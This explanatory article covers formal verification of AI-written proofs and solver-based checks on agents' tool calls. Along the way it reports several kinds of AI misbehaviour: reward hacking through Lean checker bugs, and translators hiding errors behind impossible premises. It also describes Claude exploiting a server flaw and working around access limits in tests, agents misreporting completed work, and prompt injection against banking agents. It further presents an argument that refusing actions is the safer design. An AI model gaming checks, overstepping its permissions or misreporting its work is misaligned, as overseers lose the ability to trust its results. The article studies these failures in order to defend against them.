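A new command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs a proof through con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. It also runs the proof through a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where an ordinary program might continue and give a wrong answer.

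### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had an important proof to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has many consequences for prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to read in a day.

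Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran checks with the help of Claude Code and published the results that evening. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the proof used only the three standard axioms, and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The table gives the checkers' results at that time.

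| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled files | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only with a higher limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as bundled with Lean 4.36 | declined |

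The bundled versions declined because they didn't support one data type that the proof uses, not because they found an error. The newer con-leche supported that type.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which Con-ron and several other independent checkers had examined. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. No kernel can vet that statement, but experts had already done so.

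Few mathematical results of any length have passed checks this thorough. For the theorem to be false, several checkers written in different languages would have to share a mistake or contain separate bugs that let the same invalid proof through. The proof about con-leche would also have to be wrong, or its compiled program faulty. An inconsistency in set theory could also undermine the guarantee, but it would undermine most other mathematics too.

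The method will be harder to apply to larger proofs. The exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for the full comparison. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of over a billion. He expects external checkers will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

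### Whether agents will exploit checker bugs

A model trained to write Lean proofs and rewarded whenever the checker accepts could exploit a soundness bug to earn the reward without proving the theorem, much as the agent that wrote a database without storing data exploited a predictable benchmark. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

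His observation is some evidence, since he follows Lean's bugs closely, but he might not see what happens during training inside AI companies. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on the question, made by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year someone will post a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result, that the proof will pass comparator, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it reported by searching for them, or whether some came from models that were cheating in training.

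Thomas also expects models to cheat and more soundness bugs to turn up, but bets that experts will catch a flawed proof sooner. A proof that passes comparator has to exist as an exported file, which contains only data and can't run code. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with other tools. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, the elaborator rejects it immediately.

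## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The checks on the Riemann proof were convincing partly because experts had already examined the formal statement. Few statements get that much attention. A kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives, so even a flawless proof may be worthless if that statement differs from what the author meant.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. In slightly different notation, his plausible Lean version is:

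```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero fixes it.

This mistake would surface when someone tried to prove the theorem, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A true statement with the wrong meaning is more dangerous because a kernel can accept its proof. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, Karazoupis asked for primes p and q with p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even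 n from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in an online version of comparator correctly accepted the proof. But 6 was the only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested that equals 3 + 3.

Comparator protects against a changed statement only if the challenge file contains the right one. Rute (2025) raised this issue with Lean users in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, when people outside mathematics began offering Lean code as evidence that they had solved open problems.

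### OpenAI's 722 papers

According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), models worked for about three hours on each result in OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. Buzzard says 290 results have Lean code, although his figure of 45% would make it about 325.

For about 38 of those 290 results, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. He adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. He has the impression that OpenAI published the papers before some of the formalizations were complete.

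OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because three papers chosen at random would all lack code about a fifth of the time. The code itself is a better reason to trust a paper, once someone has confirmed that the code compiles and that its formal statement matches the paper's.

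### Statements that take thousands of lines

An expert can check a two-line statement against the intended theorem in a minute, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts involved.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each of these groups belongs to one of several families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully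 checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this argument doesn't cover every mistake. If a definition were too broad, the list would include too much, and the theorem would be weaker than intended but still provable.

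### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as both a conventional paper and a Lean proof (*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong.

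They distinguish two tasks that both go by the name of autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by an AI system:

- In the first task, someone has already translated the theorem's statement faithfully. The AI system receives a prose proof and has to produce a Lean proof of that statement. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result.
- In the second task, the system has to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning.

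If a system turns a prose proof into a valid formal one, that is no evidence that the prose proof is right, because the system can repair or replace the argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

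They found two mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes work. One is in an estimate that limits the size of a function's first m derivatives. The paper's version needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The other is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different argument and gets a different formula.

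The first mismatch doesn't suggest an error in the paper. The estimate sums contributions from waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. Taking m derivatives multiplies each contribution by about |k|ᵐ, and another part of the calculation multiplies it by |k|. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives give a factor of 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves 1/|k|³. About r frequencies lie at a distance of about r from zero, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than necessary, but its weaker estimate is enough to prove the theorem.

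Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. That is reasonable for mathematicians who want to learn from its argument or reuse its lemmas. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

Another complaint is about the problem itself. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole is presumably that the official problem allows an external force to act on the fluid, which OpenAI's proof uses. If so, the formal statement can match the official wording exactly and still not express the question that many mathematicians cared about.

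### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on the second kind of autoformalization. They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

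If N exists, the remark is trivially true and easy to translate. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no N, r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse. A translator that is right for every polynomial must therefore be able to tell whether N exists, which is impossible:

1. To show that a particular n has no solution, a program must rule out infinitely many combinations of x₁ to x₉. No program can do this for every polynomial.
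2. Suppose the program could consult an oracle that always knows whether a given computation will stop. It could then settle any single n by asking whether a search for solutions would stop.
3. It would still have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If every n has a solution, it will never finish.

They prove that no other method avoids this problem, even with the oracle. More complicated definitions of N make the question harder without limit.

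Lean doesn't catch the resulting mistranslations. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The result applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or say that none exists. It does not apply to one that may say "I don't know", or to one that asks the author to prove that N exists. Human translators face the same limit. Mathematicians normally show that an object exists before they use it, so the theorem is little evidence of how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers.

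In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. AI systems had also done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the part on algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. These comments cover only a small part of the project, but all the code they describe had compiled.

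### Verified programs and what they prove

In software, the specification takes the place of the theorem's statement. Until recently, the main obstacle was the proof. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires. Langley (2026) reports in *We have proof automation now* that they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Langley expects language models to remove much of this work, because once the specification is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like as long as it exists.

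Recent results support him. In October 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 published a proof that covers the behavior of a complete Linux program's machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the project, which combines frontier models with expert guidance. Because the proof is about the machine code, a compiler bug can't invalidate it.

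Another example is lean-zip, a data-compression program written in Lean. As Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, explains, its proof establishes that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, whatever the compression setting. This is an essential property, but an invented program that compresses nothing has it too:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
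def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, and `rfl` proves the theorem because the two sides are the same once Lean fills in the definitions. The round-trip property alone therefore can't distinguish a good compressor from a useless one.

Adding a requirement that every file shrink would make the specification impossible to satisfy. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shrank them all would have to turn two different files into the same one, and decompression could not recover both. A specification can limit how much a file may grow, but engineers have to measure how well a program compresses typical files.

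Sometimes a second property makes a specification stricter. In *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4*, Porto and de Melo verified a serializer and a parser for MQTT, a protocol for small connected devices. The serializer turns a message into bytes, and the parser turns bytes back into a message. They proved that parsing a serialized message returns the original message, and that whenever the parser accepts some bytes, serializing the resulting message gives exactly those bytes. The second property rules out a parser that accepts malformed data. But if the serializer and the parser both use the wrong order for two fields, both properties still hold, and the program can't communicate with other MQTT devices. To exclude that error, someone has to compare the definitions with the official description of the protocol.

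### How good AI-written specifications are

AI systems can also write the specification, but they do this less reliably. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect evidence for this in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on the blog of the formal verification company Runtime Verification. They begin with a success, in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software kit for building agents. This led to 16 code changes that fixed real bugs. An imperfect formal model can still expose bugs, because engineers can confirm each one in the actual code. But a claim that the code has no bugs depends on both the model and the specification being right.

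In one cited study, an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the intended meaning. If both percentages refer to all the statements, about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.

Another study gave AI translators steps that were deliberately wrong. One was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A translator called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion could be proved, because anything follows from a contradiction. All the specially trained translators in the study sometimes hid errors this way, and the ones best at translating correct statements did it most.

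The results for software are similar. In tests with Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures. Frontier models also described real distributed systems in TLA+, a modeling language. Their descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe how a particular program implements a well-known algorithm, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with that program.

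Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, because correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. It takes less work to run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Engineers can also test a specification, as in mutation testing, by writing deliberately bad programs, such as a compressor that compresses nothing, and checking whether the specification excludes them.

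### Translating everyday reasoning

Some researchers use the same approach on ordinary arguments. A language model translates the argument into logic, and a solver checks it. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, it checks whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true. In the rain example, "if it rains, the road is wet", "it rains" and "the road is not wet" can't all be true, so the premises entail that the road is wet.

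Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system, VeriCoT, that checks a model's written reasoning step by step:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts or follows from what the system has accepted so far.
3. If it does neither, a language model proposes additional premises from the source document or from common sense, and the solver checks again.
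4. The system reports the step as contradictory, unsupported or untranslatable if it fails.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the system must determine whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Under the document's rule, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie qualifies.

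Even this short example contains a translation problem. Feng and colleagues write that the added premise would contradict the step if it were "Charlie is at most 15". But the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of 15 or less, so the solver would find the step unsupported, not contradictory. People also know that Charlie must be at least 17, but the formula leaves that out.

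Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), tax law (SARA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much passing the check multiplies the odds that the final answer is right.

| Dataset | Arguments that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers among those that passed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
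| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 5.1 |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 1.7 |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 1.2 |

The check is useful for logic puzzles but adds almost nothing for biomedical questions, where it also rejects three quarters of the arguments. More arguments passed when the model could revise its reasoning after a failed check. On ProofWriter, 60.1% then passed, but the share of right answers among them fell slightly, to 90.1%. Correctness is judged only by the final answer, so an argument that passed the check and reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as a success.

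*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin) has a language model translate a whole argument at once into a program for the solver. The model may add common knowledge that the text leaves unstated. FoVer reports an error if the premises contradict each other, which blocks the trick in the 3ˣ = 5 example. It also reports an error if the model has added the conclusion as an assumption. The table gives results, in percent, for GPT-4o with common knowledge.

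| Dataset | Translations that ran | Right when they ran | Right overall | Model without solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 91.0 | 98.4 | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| FOLIO | 96.1 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| REVEAL-MuSiQue | 80.8 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 55.0 |
| REVEAL-StrategyQA | 71.7 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 79.2 |

ProofWriter and FOLIO contain logic problems, and FOLIO's use more natural language. The task in the two REVEAL sets is to judge whether other language models' reasoning is logically correct. FoVer did much worse than the model alone on StrategyQA, partly because Pei and colleagues counted every translation that failed to run as a wrong answer. If the system used the model's own verdicts in those cases, and 79% of them were right, the overall score would be about 82%.

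Adding common knowledge helped on the REVEAL sets but lowered GPT-4o's score on ProofWriter from 95.5% to 89.5%, because the rules in those puzzles often contradict real-world facts. Both systems used models from 2024, and newer models probably write fewer broken translations.

Better models can't remove ambiguity from the text. One StrategyQA argument contains the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which has several possible meanings, and a translator has to choose one. First-order logic also has no word for "usually". If the translator turns "Wet roads are usually slippery" into "All wet roads are slippery", the solver will prove that a wet road is slippery even after the council has gritted it. If the translator leaves the sentence out, the solver will reject the sensible conclusion that an ungritted wet road is probably slippery.

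## Checking an agent's actions and reports

Rules for an agent's actions are often easier to state in logic than everyday reasoning, because many of them concern amounts, dates and database records. A shop might permit refunds within 30 days of purchase and up to the order total. A program placed between the agent and its tools can check each proposed refund against this rule before the refund is issued. Schema validation can't do this, because a call for a refund of 80 is well formed whatever the order total.

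### A refund that breaks a rule

Suppose the agent proposes to refund 80 on an order of 60 that the customer placed 12 days ago.

1. In advance, an engineer writes the rule as a formula: days ≤ 30 and amount ≤ total.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the checking program translates it into facts. It takes the amount, 80, from the call and looks up the order's total, 60, and its age, 12 days, in the database.
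3. It gives a solver these facts together with the negation of the rule, and the solver determines whether they can all be true.
4. If they can, the call breaks the rule and the program blocks it. Otherwise the tool runs.

In a format that many solvers accept, the question looks like this:

```
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const total Int)
(declare-const days Int)
(assert (= amount 80))
(assert (= total 60))
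(assert (= days 12))
(assert (not (and (<= days 30) (<= amount total))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The last assertion is true if either half of the rule fails. The order is recent enough, but 80 is more than 60, so the solver returns `sat` with the counterexample amount = 80, total = 60 and days = 12. The program can pass this to the agent, which may then propose 60. The solver returns `unsat` for that amount because neither half of the rule fails.

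When every value is known, an ordinary comparison gives the same answer as a solver. A solver is more useful for checking a plan before the values are known. Suppose the agent plans to look up an order and, if it is at most 30 days old, refund whatever the customer asks for. The program now leaves out the three known values and asserts only that days ≤ 30. The solver might return amount = 1, total = 0 and days = 0, which shows that the plan can break the rule. If the plan also requires amount ≤ total, no counterexample exists, and the plan follows the rule for every order.

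*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) applies this approach to written policies. A language model helps people translate the policy into constraints, and a solver checks each tool call against them.

### What a passed check leaves open

An answer of `unsat` proves that the call satisfies the stated rule, provided the facts are right. If the agent gives the wrong order number, the program looks up the wrong total. The agent's own claims are also a poor source of facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate, a program that accepts or refuses each tool call using only facts from tool results and the user's messages. If a web page tricks the agent into saying that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores the claim.

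Rules may also be missing. The refund rule above doesn't restrict which card receives the money. In a test on retail tasks, 40 violations got past the NOMOS gate, and 21 of them broke one of two rules that the gate lacked, one of which was about where refunds go.

Some rules are hard to express as a formula. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. Fixed programs could check 16 of them, but checking the other four during training required judgment, for example about whether the agent had disclosed internal pricing.

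Actions that are each permitted can also produce a forbidden result together. Two refunds of 40 on an order of 60 each pass the check, although together they exceed the total. The rule has to include earlier refunds on the order (earlier refunds + amount ≤ total). The actions can also involve different tools. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer files and to send emails, but not to email a customer's file to a stranger.

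### Violations caught and valid work blocked

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such sequences. The checker records an agent's tool calls as a list of events and uses a solver to check whether adding the next call would break a rule. In one case, an agent processing video from a car estimated the camera's motion, skipped the required validation and used the estimate to mark moving objects. Every call looked harmless, and the final file passed its format checks.

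VIGIL was tested on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule, and compared with three alternatives. These were AgentSpec, which applies rules to one proposed action at a time; Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls; and a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run.

| Checker | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Valid runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
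| Model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 96% of the violating runs and flagged 10% of the valid ones, so when it accepts a run, the odds that the run is valid rise by a factor of about 22. Li and colleagues selected runs whose documentation stated an enforceable rule, so these rates apply to violations of written rules. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL was barely better than the best alternative.

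In one of the three missed runs, the agent used a script that deleted a file without the required integrity check. The deletion happened inside the script, so VIGIL had no separate tool call to examine. One of the false alarms came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model that translated the rule dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

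Yu, Kim and Choi tested their gate on live agents in τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, using a model with 26 billion parameters. They counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules because the gate would look perfect if measured by its own rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
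| Violations among them | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The gate refused 226 attempted changes by the airline agent. The agent made only a third as many changes as it did without the gate, but completed at least as many tasks. In airline tasks, a forbidden change usually spoils the final result, so refusing it gives the agent a chance to find a permitted solution.

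To find out how often the gate blocks valid calls, Yu, Kim and Choi examined 109 calls that the gate would have refused, all from successful runs without it. Another language model judged 57 of them permitted. In 48 of these cases, the disagreement was about whether a clause of the policy lets a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes. The gate was right in six of the others and wrong in three, and the researchers found a fourth error among the remaining 52 refusals. About 4% of the 109 refusals were therefore mistaken if each change needs its own "yes", or nearly half if one "yes" can cover several.

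All four clear errors came from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The gate also refused cabin upgrades that kept the same flights, which the policy permits. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules would not have revealed it.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent first writes a plan, a verifier checks every path through it, and a monitor then checks each call. The paper reports no violations on 207 tasks with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% for the same model without these checks.

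The result of zero violations is less impressive than it sounds, because the same rules were used to block calls and to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The monitor accounted for most of the reduction in violations. On the airline tasks, verifying GPT-5.4 mini's plans reduced violations from 13 to 10, and the full system with the monitor had none.

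A gate can stop a call, but it can't make the agent take a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. A verified plan can require such a step. Soteria's verifier checks that every successful path through the plan includes it.

### Comparing the report with the environment

A deterministic rule check gives the same verdict before or after an action if it has the same information both times. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a simulated check before each call and a check after the run agreed on all 2,975 tool calls. A check after the run can't prevent violations, but it can examine the final result.

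A checker should examine the result of an agent's actions directly instead of relying on the agent's report. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that appear to finish a task but leave behind a forbidden change, such as a cancelled booking. Suppose an agent reports that it has issued a refund of 60. The checker can look in the payments table for exactly one new refund, with the right order number, amount and card. It should also compare the rest of the database with a copy from before the run, because a search for the refund alone would miss a cancelled order. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass, the checker can read the test program's log, or rerun the tests if the agent could have edited the log.

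Benchmarks use several versions of this check. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a run in τ²-bench succeeds only if the final database is right and certain statements in ordinary language are true. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also checks the agent's calls and counts a run as wrongful if the agent made any change not on the task's list of correct changes.

A correct final database doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. In the retail test without a gate, 52 of the 239 successful runs contained a violation, mostly a second change made without a new confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, 24 of the runs still contained a violation.

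Benchmark designers know what the final database should contain, but a company using an agent usually doesn't. The company can still check that each claim in the agent's report matches a record, and that general conditions hold, such as that no order's refunds exceed its total.

### Evidence files for judgments

Some requirements can't be checked against a record. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Niko Matsakis (2026) gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominently", so Matsakis lets an agent judge and has it write an evidence file with its conclusion, its reasons and the inputs it used, which here could be the code for each form.

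His tool, Habeas Codicem, adds an automatic test to a software project. The test passes only if every requirement has an evidence file and the listed inputs are complete and accurate. For example, if a developer labels a function as part of a requirement's implementation, the file must include that function. When someone redesigns a form, the test fails until the agent reconsiders whether the warning is still prominent.

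No machine checks the reasons, so an agent can list all the right inputs, reach the wrong conclusion and pass. The test does guarantee that the judgment refers to the current code and that a reviewer can see what it was based on. Matsakis expects other agents to reread old evidence files and find oversights, a process he calls a correctness ratchet. This works only if later agents notice things the first one missed.

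### When the check must come first

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which a check after the run comes too late. During tests and internal use, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

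A reviewer can learn from the transcript that Claude submitted a form, but by then the form is in another organization's system, and someone there may have acted on it. By contrast, a company can restore the old value after a wrong entry in its own database if it finds the mistake before anyone relies on it.

Whether an action can be reversed also determines whether it is cheaper to check it before or after it happens. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, ten of them wrong, and a checker flags those ten along with 50 valid ones. Staff review all 60 whether the check comes before or after payment. Checking before payment makes 50 customers wait, which costs the shop 100 a day if each delay costs 2. Checking afterwards means recovering ten payments, which costs 50 a day if each recovery costs 5, so the later check is cheaper. If the payments can't be recovered and the average wrong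 refund is 60, the later check costs 600 a day and checking first is cheaper.

Engineers can sometimes make an action reversible, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. Anthropic took stronger measures. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier measure, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier can detect attempts that nobody described in advance, but it can also miss some.

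### Delay, lost work and upkeep

The delay from a check depends mostly on whether it calls a language model. The NOMOS gate takes about three millionths of a second per decision. When Yu, Kim and Choi replaced it with a language model that read the conversation before each change, runs took 74% longer. VIGIL takes 4.4 seconds per run on average, including 0.3 seconds for the solver. Translating the rules takes most of the rest, and Li and colleagues suggest storing the translations for reuse.

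With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On long tasks with files and documents, which need only one plan, Soteria lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43. The agent finished 19% of these long tasks with Soteria and 30% without it. However, without Soteria it finished only 12% without breaking a rule.

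The main drawback of checking an agent's actions can be the legitimate work that the check blocks. In a banking test, attackers hid instructions, such as to send them money, in data that an agent read. The attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the NOMOS gate and in none of 288 with it. The gate allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in past transactions. It also blocked a user's own request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. On other sets of tasks, where legitimate work often means acting on something the agent has just read, the gate lowered the completion rate by up to 76 percentage points.

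People also have to write the rules and keep them up to date. He et al. spent a few hours on each of three areas and wrote 24 to 41 formulas for each. Language models can draft rules from a written policy, but their drafts contain errors that a gate will enforce literally. In one NOMOS draft, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two tools that authenticate them. In another, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. When the researchers replayed old conversations, that rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

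### Whether agents need formal methods

*Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* argues that agents and formal methods must be combined, because language models can't guarantee correctness by themselves and formal methods are too laborious for most users without a model's help. In one of its examples, GPT-4o wrote a formal description of a car's locking system that allowed the key to be locked inside. A verification tool found a sequence of steps that would lock the key in the car, and GPT-4o used that sequence to correct the description.

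Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, would let an agent act only after a solver has failed to find a counterexample to the safety of its plan. He reverses the presumption of innocence because, he argues, an unsafe action harms society more than a refused one. A refusal does little harm, in his view, because the model can write another plan. One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, which a minimum-price rule would have prevented.

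Trying another plan helps only if an acceptable one exists. In the banking test, any plan that paid the bill would have broken the rule about recipients. Meijer calls his method watertight because an independent checker rejects bogus proofs, but the checker can only check a plan against the business rules it has.

Other critics accept fixed rules but doubt that they need a solver or prover. Yu, Kim and Choi found that 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop had structural defects, such as blocking the tool that would satisfy them. Their program detected these defects without either, by comparing each rule with the names and inputs of the available tools. It could not detect the inverted rule about overdue bills, which only the replayed conversations exposed. Soteria's verifier can establish more, including that a plan never gets stuck, so such a verifier is most useful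 for long tasks in which an early action can make the goal unreachable.

Matsakis likes tools such as Lean but doubts that proofs will be enough. Someone has to write the formal statements, some requirements are hard to formalize, and too much rigor early in a project can hinder the work. Agents also need time to find proofs, and Matsakis expects developers to skip a proof whenever it would be more of a burden than the mistake it prevents.
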